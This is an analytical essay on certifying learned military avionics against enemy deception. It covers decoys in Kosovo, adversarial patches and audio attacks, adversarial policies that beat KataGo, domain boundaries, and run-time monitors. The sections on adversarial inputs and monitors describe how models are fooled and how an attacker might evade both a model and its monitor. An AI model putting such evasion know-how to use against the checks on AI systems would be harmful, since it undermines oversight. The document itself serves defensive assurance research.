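During NATO's 78-day air campaign against Yugoslavia, pilots had to find Serb tanks and artillery in Kosovo from a safe height. In *Attacking Fielded Forces*, Haun (2019) recalls flying an A-10 attack aircraft above 10,000 feet and seeing more decoys as the war went on. He and his colleagues searched by eye, with binoculars. Serb troops also made themselves look harmless by driving civilian vehicles, which NATO's rules barred pilots from attacking.

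How many real targets NATO hit became a public dispute. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) sets out the competing counts:

| Count | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| Serb military, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |

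NATO reached its September figures by checking pilots' reports against other evidence and sending a team to 429 locations. *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* (Castle, 1999) breaks down the results for 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. The team found 26 destroyed vehicles on the ground and accepted another 67 strikes based on several sources. It attributed 19 to duplicate reports and 9 to decoys, and could not confirm the remaining 60. An Associated Press report carried by CBS News (1999) also attributes the reduced totals to repeated hits on the same targets and to decoys.

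*Newsweek* challenged even the lower count. According to *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed, says US* (Dejevsky, 2000), the magazine had obtained an internal Air Force report that logged only 58 accurate strikes, against the 744 NATO had "confirmed" at the end of the war. Rebecca Grant, an Air Force consultant who wrote *True Blue*, replied that *Newsweek* had seen only a working draft from one part of the investigation, and argued that Serb forces had used about a hundred heavy transporters to remove damaged vehicles before the survey team began work in July. *Newsweek* answered in a letter to Air & Space Forces Magazine that the investigators had a case for only 77 tanks until they reclassified 16 strikes first logged as multiple hits. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* maintains that 93 was, if anything, too low, because pilots had probably hit another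 60 tanks that the method could not confirm.

These figures are too uncertain to give a reliable decoy rate. Nine decoys in 181 strikes on tanks is 5%, and Grant's total for all types of target, 25 decoys among 1,102 validated strikes, is 2%. If all 60 unconfirmed strikes on tanks had also hit decoys, the share for tanks would be 38%. It could be even higher, because NATO accepted a strike if one other source supported the pilot's report, and that source could be the cockpit video. The video can show that a bomb hit something shaped like a tank, but a decoy that fooled the pilot may also fool whoever watches the recording. According to Grant, nearly half of the validated strikes had three or more sources, but the additional sources help rule out decoys only if some of them recorded a feature other than the target's appearance.

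Haun returned in 2010 and visited six of the places he had attacked. Witnesses confirmed his reports of strikes where he had seen the target himself, but not the one where he had inferred it from other visual cues. He calls his evidence anecdotal and biased, partly because unexploded bombs kept him away from the areas where the Serbs had placed many of their decoys. The campaign does establish that counterfeits work on trained people as well as on learned models, so a model that recognizes targets as well as an expert can still attack a decoy.

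### Adversarial inputs outside the laboratory

An adversarial input exploits a particular model's calculations. The attacker works out which changes to an input would most alter the model's output, then makes them while keeping the input almost the same to a human observer. Early experiments altered the pixels of digital images, and later ones showed that printed or moulded objects could have the same effect in front of a camera. Anish Athalye and colleagues made a patterned plastic turtle that a vision model classified as a rifle. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put small stickers on a stop sign, which a model classified as a speed limit sign with more than 90% confidence.

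In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, asked which of these attacks would be practical in war. They considered an enemy who wants to hide a valuable object from cameras, imaging radar and radio interception. They left decoys for later work, so their conclusions apply only to hiding.

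For the camera test, Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep through high desert while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. They printed patches designed to stop three detection models from finding the Jeep, and they assumed that the enemy knew the models completely. When they inserted the patches digitally, detection fell to nearly zero for all three models. The printed patches also disrupted detection at low altitude, but above about 100 feet the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers estimate that a patch would have to be at least as large as a football field to work at realistic surveillance distances.

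They add that even a patch with a 99% success rate would fail to hide a moving vehicle from video. At 30 frames a second, a 1% failure rate gives one correct detection every 3.3 seconds. However, this calculation assumes that errors in successive frames are independent. Successive frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the gaps between detections could be much longer.

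They simulated small metal reflectors on top of vehicles in radar images. The detection model's score on a standard 0-to-100 measure of precision fell from 57 to 32, then recovered to 56 after they retrained the model on images with reflectors. They point out that an enemy could instead transmit false radar signals that put misleading objects anywhere in the image and also fool human analysts. They think an enemy who could do this would have no reason to use a trick that works only on AI.

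Their test of speaker identification gave the clearest comparison between sophisticated and crude methods. The model correctly identified 82% of speakers in unaltered recordings. Accuracy fell to 70% with an adversarial method, 56% with added static, and 32% with a lower sampling rate. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the adversarial method, because its inventors had designed it to disrupt transcription. Still, an enemy has little reason to prefer it, particularly as it did not survive radio transmission.

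Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to American forces than academic research suggests, since cheaper methods often work better. They also found attacks closer to practical use, including one against speaker identification that had succeeded in 70% to 100% of laboratory trials when a loudspeaker played the altered sound to a microphone. Browne and colleagues are more pessimistic, citing experiments in which barely perceptible changes to radar images made a model misidentify military vehicles up to 64% of the time. The result applies in the field only if the enemy can make such changes reach the sensor.

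### How much access the attacker needs

Critics of laboratory results often object that the researchers have access no enemy would have. The researchers often know every parameter of the model, and they can change its input directly. A real enemy would have to steal the software or capture an aircraft to learn the parameters, and break into the aircraft's computers to change the input directly.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much an attacker's knowledge matters, using a simple image classifier that correctly classified 73% of normal images. They attacked it five times, varying how much the attacker knew. An attacker without the real model trained a substitute, designed the attack against it, and relied on the two models making similar mistakes.

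| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Every parameter of the model | 8% |
| Training data and design | 10% |
| Design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Secrecy improved the defender's accuracy by only ten percentage points. Accuracy rose by another two points when the researchers blurred the uninformed attacker's training images to imitate an enemy with different sensors. These numbers should be treated with caution because the classifier was already weak, and the researchers suspect that the images may have been so uniform that any substitute would resemble the original. A library of secret radar recordings would be harder to imitate. Even so, the experiment is a reason not to rely on secrecy alone.

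Control over the input seems to matter much more than knowledge of the model. In all five attacks the attacker could change every pixel, and the Jeep test shows the effect of losing that control. The objection is therefore weak on knowledge of the model but strong on the physical delivery of an attack, at least for cameras.

Radar identification may be different, because the enemy produces the input. A radar crew that wants the hypothetical assistant to mistake Radar B for Radar C can alter its own pulses before transmitting them, without printing a patch or breaking into a computer. The altered radar must still guide missiles, and the change must survive noise, missing pulses and any processing before the model. Zhang and colleagues did not test systems that identify radars, partly to keep their report unclassified, so their results don't show how difficult such an attack would be.

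The National Academies' chapter treats cyber intrusion as the most likely danger and strong cyber defence as the first protection, but notes that an enemy can also alter the environment so that a model misclassifies an object. A monitor that looks for traces of tampering can help, although an attacker who knows about it can search for inputs that fool both the model and the monitor.

### Unfamiliar tactics and the game of Go

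The board game Go is a good test of whether all these failures come from incomplete domains and poor sensors, and whether a model would be safe if every relevant parameter were written down and measured perfectly. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture stones by surrounding them. Every point is empty, black or white, and the rules determine which moves are legal. The domain is completely specified, and an opponent cannot leave it without breaking the rules.

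KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than the strongest humans. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. Using only legal moves, their program learned to steer the game towards positions in which KataGo's stones formed a ring, and then to surround and capture the ring before KataGo responded to the danger. It did not become a stronger player in general. The attack could beat KataGo even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions before each move, so more calculation did not reliably correct the mistake.

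One author, a skilled Go player, learned the method and used it without a computer's help during play to defeat several other superhuman programs, so the weakness was not limited to one model. Browne and colleagues write that amateur players beat KataGo in more than 97% of matches, but the trained program achieved that rate, and the human games are a separate result.

KataGo's developers responded with adversarial training, which means adding positions from the attack to the program's training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defense by training an existing attacking program further against the December 2023 version of KataGo. The attacker won 65% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. In February 2024 the developers added positions from this new attack and from another one. After more training, the attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024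 version, even though KataGo now examined 65,536 positions per move.

The later attacks used rings of different shapes, all easy for a human to handle. They won less often than the original attack had against undefended versions, so the training did make KataGo harder to beat. The researchers think it may also have narrowed the range of attacks that work. But KataGo had learned to defend against the examples in its training data without fully learning the general principle behind them.

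This was an adversarial attack because the researchers searched for weaknesses in a particular model. It also shows the danger of unfamiliar tactics, since the damage came from the sequence of moves and no single move or position had to look abnormal. A list of permitted board positions could not have blocked the attack without also blocking ordinary Go.

Something similar could defeat the invented assistant even if it identifies every radar correctly. Suppose a Radar B transmits 60 kilometres ahead, and the assistant correctly advises a turn to keep its distance. The enemy has watched earlier flights, knows where aircraft usually go after such a turn, and has placed a second missile battery there with its radar off. Every pulse is genuine and every measured value lies inside the domain, so the assistant works as designed, but the turn brings the aircraft within range of a battery it cannot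 detect.

The Go example overstates the danger in one respect, because Wang and colleagues could play against KataGo itself as often as their computers allowed. An enemy without a copy of the assistant would see only how real aircraft responded. But both sides also learn during a war. Haun found that the same tactics rarely worked in Kosovo for more than a few days. Zhang and colleagues expect that developing a countermeasure would take days to weeks after someone notices the attack, although updating the model could take only hours.

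## Whether a boundary can be written for combat

The case against written domains in combat takes four steps:

1. Developers write a domain as ranges of conditions that they foresaw before the aircraft entered service.
2. An enemy chooses conditions because the developers did not foresee them.
3. Evidence about the model's performance applies only inside the domain.
4. The assurance therefore lapses when an enemy acts, which is when the crew needs it most.

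Browne and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the shortage of data. They argue that intelligence about an enemy is always incomplete, so a military cannot produce training data for air combat before the fighting starts, when it needs them. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence RASAI Capability* adds that learning from labelled examples requires comprehensive and representative data, whereas military data may be sparse, degraded or deliberately adversarial.

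The four steps hang together, but they overstate what an enemy can do and understate what can go wrong inside the domain.

### What developers can foresee

Developers who specify a range of "400 to 500 microseconds" have probably never thought about 437 microseconds in particular, but they can still test the model around that value. Similarly, they can foresee that an enemy will use decoys without knowing which ones. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* (de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, Airbus Defence and Space, 2025) includes the requirement that a hypothetical drone that recognises targets in infrared images should be robust against decoys that mimic real targets.

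Simulation can reveal more of what an enemy might do if the simulated enemy also learns. *Are You REDy?* describes GhostPlay, a research project of the German armed forces in which AI plays both sides and each side learns to counter the other. One study, of about 1.8 million simulated scenarios, sent swarms of small attack drones and missiles against the Gepard, an anti-aircraft gun system. Against an automated Gepard, a swarm that flew low and slowly succeeded in four missions out of ten, while swarms that had learned to coordinate succeeded in eight, using tactics nobody had scripted. The article's funder also sponsors GhostPlay, and the article recommends the simulation to allied forces, so the figures need independent confirmation. The idea of testing against a learning enemy is still sound, because scripted enemies mostly behave as their designers expect, and a domain tested only against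 them will look more complete than it is.

Institutions can also ignore threats they have already foreseen. In 2002, the U.S. armed forces held Millennium Challenge, an exercise that cost $250 million and involved more than 13,500 service members. Paul Van Riper, who commanded the enemy side, used unconventional tactics and won major victories in the opening hours. The organisers then restarted the exercise and restricted what his forces could do, leaving out tactics that everyone involved now knew about.

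### What an enemy can choose

Enemies choose actions that work and are within their means, and many of these are quite predictable. The same article quotes a press account of how Iran found gaps in Israel's defences by trial and error during their 2025 missile war. Iran launched more advanced missiles from more places and varied the timing and pattern of its attacks. As the war went on, it fired fewer missiles, but a larger share got through. Any planner would have listed launch site, missile type and time of day as parameters, but the gaps lay in particular combinations of them.

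Physics further limits the crew of Radar B if they want a wartime mode that the invented assistant has never encountered. The missiles reach 40 kilometres, so in the simplest design the pulse interval must be at least 2 × 40,000 / *c*, or about 267 microseconds. Modern radars can use shorter intervals by alternating between several of them and comparing the echoes, but this requires suitable hardware.

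Changing the frequency has bigger drawbacks. The width of a radar beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. With a 2-metre antenna at 9.4 GHz, the beam is about 640 metres wide at a distance of 40 kilometres. At 3.1 GHz it would be about 1,900 metres wide, which is much worse for guiding a missile, and the transmitter would probably not work at that frequency. A new mode also takes time, because engineers have to test it without letting foreign receivers record it and crews have to train with it. Much of the surprise is gone after the first night of use.

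This is the strongest reply to the case against domains, because signals from real weapons can then be new to a model only within limits that engineers can estimate. The reply is weaker for decoys, because a transmitter on a truck doesn't have to guide anything and can send whatever pulses its hardware can generate. But a decoy is useful only if the other side takes it for something familiar, so its signals will tend to fall inside the domain.

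That shows that the third step overstates what domains can do. As in the earlier example of a common and a rare radar, an enemy can reduce a model's accuracy by changing the mix of inputs while every signal stays within its written range. Switching on decoys can have a similar effect, and the aircraft may never detect the change.

### Four kinds of boundary

How far the argument succeeds depends on what the boundary consists of. Developers of a full-sized version of the invented assistant could draw it in at least four ways (all values illustrative):

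- A dated catalogue lists known emitters, such as "the 300 emitters in the library of 1 October, in their recorded modes".
- Physical limits admit any signal that a practical radar could send, such as "pulsed signals from 2 to 18 GHz with intervals of 50 to 5,000 microseconds".
- Limits on mission and function restrict when the assistant works and what it may do, such as "transit flights above 5,000 metres, and only advice to turn away".
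- An assumed enemy capability states what the other side can do, such as "no more than 40 false transmitters and no copy of the model".

The catalogue and the physical limits differ most in how much testing they need. Suppose the assistant now measures six parameters and the developers divide each into ten bins. The physical limits then enclose a million cells. At the earlier figure of 300 error-free examples per cell, covering them all takes 300 million examples.

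The catalogue is far smaller. If each of the 300 emitters has five modes, and each mode must appear in 20 combinations of signal strength and missing pulses, there are 30,000 cells and the developers need nine million examples. Simulation could supply most of these because the pulses are known. But the aircraft leaves the domain as soon as an enemy radar uses a sixth mode.

Civilian engineers have ways of reducing such numbers. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) calls for tests that cover all essential scenarios, since nobody can enumerate every driving situation. Car makers often use classification trees, which split the inputs into branches that testers then combine. A common rule is to try every pair of values at least once, which takes fewer than 200 well-chosen tests for six parameters with ten bins each. These tests will expose errors that depend on one or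 two parameters, which may be most of the errors that would occur by chance, but an enemy can look for an error that appears only with a particular combination of four.

How much this matters depends on how quickly the enemy can search for failures. Suppose the model fails in 1,000 of the million cells. If conditions arise evenly and at random, it fails on average once in a thousand signals. An enemy who tries cells at random also needs about a thousand attempts to find a failure, but he can then repeat it at will. If he has stolen a copy of the model, a computer might find a failure in less than a second. Without a copy, he needs a real aircraft to fly past his radar for each attempt, and he has to guess from how it turns whether the trick worked. Finding the same gap in coverage could take him a second or most of a war, so a coverage figure means little without an assumption about the enemy's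 access to the model.

### Catalogues and reprogramming

A threat library is a dated catalogue, and air forces have kept them for decades. Updating one is called reprogramming. It starts when an aircraft or a listening post records a signal that matches nothing in the library. Analysts work out whether the signal comes from a new emitter, a new mode of a known one or a faulty recorder. Engineers write a new entry, check in a laboratory that it isn't confused with existing entries, and send the file to the squadrons, which load it between flights.

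This is harder with a learned model than with a lookup table, where developers can add a row without changing the others. Retraining a model changes parameters that all 300 emitters share, so developers have to repeat tests for radars that haven't changed.

The duration of the cycle decides how useful the catalogue is. For learned models, the estimates by Zhang and colleagues ranged from hours for an update to weeks for a new countermeasure. A simple calculation shows what such times mean. If new modes appear at random at an average rate of *r* per day, and each takes *T* days from first use to loaded update, the probability that the catalogue is complete at a given moment is

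*P* = e^(−*rT*)

In an illustrative case where one new mode appears each week, the catalogue is complete 14% of the time if updates take two weeks, 65% if they take three days and 93% if they take twelve hours.

The formula is too favourable to the defender, because new modes would not appear at random. A competent enemy saves several and uses them together during a large raid. Every aircraft in the first wave then flies with an outdated catalogue, even if the next update takes only an hour. Fast reprogramming still limits how long the enemy benefits from modes it may have spent years hiding. De Cacqueray and colleagues expect military models to need updates more often than civil ones, and suggest that ED-324, the industry standard in preparation, may need to change to allow this.

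The catalogue is the easiest of the four kinds of boundary to write and to cover with data. A run-time monitor can check it by comparing each signal with the entries, though somebody has to decide how close a match must be. The catalogue is weak against counterfeits because a decoy that copies Radar B matches the entry for Radar B.

### Physical limits

Physical limits last for years, a receiver can check them directly, and a war reserve mode stays inside them. But the developers then have to promise correct answers for signals nobody has recorded, and if a radar isn't in the library, every name there is wrong for it.

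The assistant could answer "unknown", or it could estimate what a radar is doing instead of identifying which radar it is. A steady beam and short pulse intervals suggest that a radar is tracking the aircraft, regardless of who built it. This inference is less reliable for radars with electronically steered beams, which can track one aircraft while searching for others. A warning that "something is probably tracking you" may still be more useful to a pilot than a confident but wrong identification.

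Limits on how fast an aircraft can move can expose some false radar targets. Suppose the assistant also used the fighter's own radar, and an enemy replayed the radar's pulses with a delay that jumped from zero to 10 microseconds within a tenth of a second. The false target would appear to move 1.5 kilometres in that time, or 15 kilometres per second, which no aircraft can do. If the enemy instead added only one microsecond of delay each second, the false target would draw away at 150 metres per second. That is an ordinary difference in speed between two aircraft, so the limit would not expose it.

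### Limits on mission and function

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* uses collision avoidance to test its method of deriving a domain. The same method can also work for a military function that is out of the enemy's reach. De Cacqueray and colleagues work through another example, a camera system that helps a tanker find the aircraft it is about to refuel. The domain's conditions include two types of receiver, the F-15 and the F-16, clear or cloudy skies, flight over sea or desert, and a range of roll angles. An enemy has little opportunity to influence these conditions, so the domain can serve nearly the same purpose as a civil one.

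The hypothetical assistant has to work where the enemy is, but its developers can limit what it may recommend. If it may only advise turning away and may never describe an area as safe, mistaking a decoy for a missile battery wastes fuel, but the assistant never explicitly sends anyone into danger. This limit protects pilots less than it appears to, because a pilot who has come to expect warnings will take silence to mean that an area is safe.

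A cap on detours has a similar flaw. If the assistant may add no more than ten minutes to a flight, decoys cannot delay it by more than ten minutes, however many there are. But if two decoys use up that allowance, the assistant must then say nothing about a real battery.

Such limits are easy to write, and the aircraft can monitor them using its own position, altitude and advice. They also reduce the number of situations to test. They reduce the harm from the four enemy acts but don't stop any of them, since a decoy looks the same on a permitted mission as on a forbidden one.

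### An assumed level of enemy capability

Computer security engineers describe an attacker by what he can and cannot do, and rarely try to list every attack. They then show that the system withstands any attacker who fits the description. The designer of an encrypted radio, for example, may assume that the enemy hears every message and knows the method of encryption but cannot try all 2¹²⁸ possible keys.

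The same approach can rescue something from the decoy problem. If an area holds *b* real batteries and the enemy can run at most *k* decoys that look identical, the share of such signals that come from real batteries is at least

*b* / (*b* + *k*)

With 10 batteries and 40 decoys, 20% of the emitters are real batteries. In the earlier example, the pilot should turn away whenever the probability of a real battery exceeds 1/51. The enemy can push the share below that level only with more than 50 decoys per battery, which here means more than 500 decoys. Under the written assumption of 40, turning away is the right advice, even though the assistant cannot tell decoys from batteries and nobody knows the exact number of decoys.

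The result assumes that every Radar B signal is equally likely to be real, but an enemy would place decoys where he wants aircraft to turn. He could still steer a whole raid, even if each turn were correct given the information available. Still, the result is a claim about performance under deception that a reviewer can check, and none of the other three boundaries includes one.

To gather data for a capability boundary, a test team tries to mislead the assistant using exactly the means the written assumption gives the enemy, such as 40 transmitters and no copy of the model. If the team fails, that is only moderate evidence that the enemy would fail too, since the enemy may have better people and more time. Engineers can sometimes go further and prove mathematically that no change to the input below a certain size will alter the model's answer.

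Monitoring is the weak point, because an aircraft cannot measure whether somebody has stolen the model. It can sometimes detect a broken assumption indirectly. For instance, if the assumption allows 10 batteries and 40 decoys, more than 50 simultaneous Radar B signals prove it wrong. Otherwise the developers depend on intelligence, which may arrive late.

| Boundary | Unfamiliar input | Counterfeit input | Adversarial input | Unfamiliar tactic |
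|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated catalogue | Outside, unless it is close to an entry | Inside | Often inside, because it starts from a known signal | Inside |
| Physical limits | Inside | Inside, unless the false target moves impossibly fast | Inside | Inside |
| Mission and function | Inside, with less harm | Inside, with less harm | Inside, with less harm | Inside, with less harm |
| Enemy capability | Inside if the assumed hardware can send it | Inside up to the assumed number | Inside up to the assumed access | Inside if the assumed forces can carry it out |

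Of the four boundaries, only the catalogue keeps out most unfamiliar inputs, and it does so by admitting very little. Redrawing the boundary around signals or missions hardly helps against counterfeits and unfamiliar tactics. The developers have to accept that these will occur inside the domain and state how much of them the system can tolerate. A sensible domain would probably combine all four boundaries, using the catalogue to determine when the assistant may name a radar and the physical limits to determine when it may give a general warning.

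### Safety, security and sensors that work as designed

Civil aviation normally handles deliberate acts under information security, which has its own rules and specialists, rather than in the operational design domain. Under EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment*, applicants assess systems against "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction" that could make an aircraft unsafe. EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* builds on this by requiring applicants to identify the security risks that machine learning introduces, document how they will reduce them and verify that the measures work.

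The concept paper names three kinds of attack. Evasion attacks use adversarial inputs, and poisoning attacks alter data to change the model's behaviour. In an oracle attack, the attacker sends the model many inputs and studies its outputs, often to prepare an evasion or poisoning attack. EASA concedes that no generally recognised protection works in all cases, and that protection may degrade faster for a learned system than for ordinary avionics. It therefore wants learned systems to fail "safely and securely" even under unforeseen attacks.

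American rules are slowly moving in the same direction. In 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed requiring makers of large aircraft, engines and propellers to protect them against unauthorised interaction. The proposed definition of such interaction, quoted in Jones Day's *New FAA Regulations Target Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in Aircraft Design* (2024), covers unauthorised access to, or disruption of, information and aircraft system interfaces. By June 2026 the FAA had not sent a final rule to the White House budget office for approval, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026), and was still setting special conditions for individual designs.

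Whether these rules cover deception through a sensor depends on what "unauthorised" means. ED-202, the industry standard for airworthiness security, covers malware and the logical effects of external systems, but not physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming, according to the scope reproduced by GlobalSpec. The revised version, ED-202A (DO-326A in the United States), also mentions forged data in its definition, according to the training slides in EU-LAC APP's *Cybersecurity in Aviation and ATM insights COCESNA ACCSA*.

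A false satellite-navigation signal could count as forged data. A decoy radar is harder to classify, because the assistant's receiver accepts every pulse that reaches it. Nobody needs authorisation to send a pulse, so no access control has failed when a false one arrives. A war reserve mode doesn't fit the definition, because the enemy is only operating his own radar, and an unfamiliar tactic doesn't fit it either. Of the four enemy acts, the civil security rules clearly cover only adversarial inputs.

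There are good reasons to keep safety and security engineering separate. Safety engineers estimate how often parts fail by chance, while security engineers estimate how much effort an attack takes, and a made-up probability of attack would corrupt a safety calculation. But both teams can leave decoys out of their analysis, the safety team because a decoy is deliberate and the security team because nobody has broken into anything.

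Decoys are also hard to classify in the safety analysis. EASA distinguishes uncertainty caused by missing data or an incomplete domain from uncertainty caused by randomness in the data. Developers can reduce the first kind by collecting more data, but they can only measure and allow for the second. More data won't remove the uncertainty about a decoy identical to a real target, yet that uncertainty isn't random, because the enemy sets the share of decoys and can change it overnight.

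Civil aviation already faces one such deception, false navigation signals. AIN's *FAA Revises GPS GNSS Interference Spoofing Guidance* (2026) reports that the guidance lists areas where these signals are known to occur, including the Black Sea, the Baltic region and the border between India and Pakistan. An airline can plan around these areas or brief its crews before they enter, which in effect limits the mission. A fighter pilot's mission, however, often leads into the area where the enemy is using deception.

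Technology is also making the two fields harder to separate. Withington (2025) writes that electronic warfare units can deliver malware by radio alongside their usual jamming, so one transmission could belong to both fields. For a combat aircraft, the analyses can probably stay separate, but one team has to be responsible for everything that arrives through a sensor. The assumed enemy capability belongs in the operational design domain, where both teams can use it.

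### Unknown unsafe scenarios

ISO 21448, a car industry standard, covers the safety of the intended functionality. It addresses hazards from a system that works as designed, with no fault or intrusion, but whose design or sensors are inadequate for the situation. The standard sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are safe. Developers handle known unsafe scenarios by changing the design or restricting the system's use. They search for unknown unsafe ones through simulation and long test drives until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

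ISO 21448 describes the decoy problem better than the security rules do, because a receiver that correctly measures a decoy's pulses is working as designed. However, the standard excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate misuse of the system, and its method assumes that the world doesn't respond to the search for hazards.

A classic estimate shows why this matters. Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together on German codes, found that the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is roughly

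*n*₁ / *N*

where *N* is the number of observations so far and *n*₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. If a patrol aircraft has recorded 10,000 signals, including 20 kinds that it recorded only once, the chance that the next signal is new is about 0.2% (illustrative). For road traffic this is a reasonable guide to how much remains unknown. A war reserve mode contributes nothing to *n*₁, because its owner has made sure that nobody records it even once. The estimate could fall year after year while the enemy's stock of hidden modes grows.

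An "unknown" unsafe scenario is one the developers don't know about. The enemy may know it well, and if so, he can cause it as often as he likes.

### Military versions of the domain

Each European country certifies its own military aircraft. Capdevila Llompart's master's thesis, *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems* (2023), found that military efforts on learned systems lagged behind civil ones, and included a proposal for a NATO standard. The European Defence Agency's *TAID White Paper* (2025) is meant to prepare for future defence standards on trustworthy AI. Thales' *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems* (2026) treats characterising the operational domain as one of the foundations of systems engineering, for defence as well as civil aviation.

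The Airbus paper by de Cacqueray and colleagues is more specific, applying the civil process line by line to the drone that recognises targets. The drone's operational design domain covers three times of day and five environments. The paper treats decoys as a robustness requirement and sets quotas for them. Decoys must appear in 10% of the images used for training and general testing, and in 40% of those used for robustness testing.

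It is right to treat decoys as something the model must withstand inside its domain, since nobody can keep them out. The quotas are less convincing, because both percentages are guesses about an enemy who can choose different ones, and the images can include only decoys that the developers know about or can imagine. If a decoy gives the same infrared image as the real target, no quota will help the model tell them apart.

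The worked example also contains an accidental omission, which does no harm here but shows how a domain can go wrong without any enemy action. The requirements for the whole system list desert, mountains, cities, coasts and forests. The more detailed requirements for the learned component list snow, forest, sea, mountains and cities. The second list adds snow, perhaps because the system must work in all four seasons, and omits desert. It also assigns a fifth of the images to each environment, so developers who followed it could deliver a recogniser that had never been trained on a desert.

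De Cacqueray and colleagues conclude that the civil process is highly relevant to military systems. They support this with requirements for two hypothetical products, but they did not train a model or test one against an opponent. Their work shows that engineers can fill in the civil documents for a combat function, but not whether a product that meets them would withstand deception. Their remedies, which include adversarial training, synthetic data and frequent updates, strengthen the model but do not change the concept of a domain. None of their requirements specifies how many decoys an enemy can deploy or what the enemy knows about the model.

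They are more original on secrecy. An air force may be unable to tell a manufacturer how it will use an aircraft or what enemy signals it has recorded, and the manufacturer then writes an incomplete or wrong domain and collects the wrong data. They propose that the customer help train the model. With the invented assistant, the manufacturer could supply the model, the training software and the physical limits, while the air force adds the secret catalogue, retrains the model and repeats the tests. The air force would then need its own machine-learning engineers, and the manufacturer would have to vouch for a design whose final training data it had never examined.

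## Detecting at run time that the domain has been left

A written domain protects a crew only if something on board detects when the aircraft has left it. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort run-time monitors by what they check:

- A domain monitor checks whether the written parameters are in range. It uses measurements such as position and altitude, and it can work without running the model.
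- A distribution monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data.
- A model monitor checks whether the output is plausible, using the answer itself or the model's internal values.

Under EASA's concept paper, the system must be able to check that its inputs stay within the specified ranges and distribution, and that its outputs stay within performance and confidence limits.

For the invented assistant, the unrecorded radar from the earlier example would fail the first check. A signal that combines ordinary values in an unusual way could pass every range check but fail the second check. If the assistant switched its identification between "Radar B" and "Radar C" five times in ten seconds, it would fail the third, since a radar doesn't change type. A good copy of Radar B's signal would pass all three checks.

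### Compiling range checks from the domain

Engineers could program every range check by hand, but then the program might not match the document. Torens, Gupta and colleagues, in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, generate the checks from the domain instead. Their example is a drone that uses a camera to find people on a landing pad:

1. An engineer draws the domain as a tree and enters the limits at its ends. The drone's altitude must be between 20 and 50 metres, with optional warnings at 25 and 45 metres.
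2. The drawing tool exports the tree as a text file.
3. A program translates each limit into RTLola, a formal language for monitoring streams of data. The result is a list of triggers, which are conditions that raise an alarm when they become true.
4. The engineer matches each parameter in the domain to a measurement that the aircraft records.

The fourth step is still manual and easy to get wrong. The domain gives altitude in metres above the ground, but the drone recorded it in millimetres above sea level. In the example, the triggers fire below 200 and above 230 metres, which are the domain's limits plus 180 metres for the height of the ground. This fixed correction works over a flat airfield but would be wrong over hills.

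The researchers ran the triggers on recordings of real drone flights and of simulated Boeing 737 flights, in which they changed the autopilot's targets to break the limits. These tests show that the translation works, but they cannot show that the limits are the right ones.

Range checks appeal to regulators because anyone can read them and test them completely. But they work only for parameters the aircraft can measure. A domain for road vehicles can mention cobblestones, for example, but a car's sensors may not distinguish them from concrete. Engineers can sometimes define such terms by measurable quantities, as with "light rain", which can be defined by droplet size and rainfall rate. If the necessary sensor is missing or broken, nobody can establish that the learned component is inside its domain, and the researchers conclude that the component cannot be used safely. A strict monitor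 would therefore switch off the radar assistant when an antenna fails, even if the remaining antennas are good enough.

### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

A distribution monitor reduces each input to a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The simplest version checks one property, such as image brightness, and flags values that were rare in the training data. Checking more properties raises the false alarm rate. If four checks each wrongly flag 1% of ordinary images, independently of one another, the monitor wrongly flags about 3.9% of them (1 − 0.99⁴).

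Separate checks also miss unusual combinations. The Mahalanobis distance is a standard remedy, because it takes into account how properties vary together. For two properties it is

*D*² = (*z*₁² − 2*ρz*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − *ρ*²)

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the deviations from the average, in standard deviations, and *ρ* is the correlation between the properties.

Suppose Radar B's pulses get longer as the interval between them grows, because its transmitter can sustain only a certain average power. In illustrative training data, the interval averages 450 microseconds with a standard deviation of 20, the pulse width averages 0.75 microseconds with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. A signal with an interval of 490 microseconds and a width of 0.95 is two standard deviations above average in both. Its squared Mahalanobis distance, *D*², is (4 − 7.2 + 4) / 0.19,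 or 4.2, so *D* is about 2. A signal with the same interval but a width of 0.55 microseconds is two standard deviations below average in width. Its *D*² is (4 + 7.2 + 4) / 0.19, or 80, so *D* is about 9. Both signals are inside Radar B's written ranges, but only the second is clearly unusual, because it combines a long interval with a short pulse.

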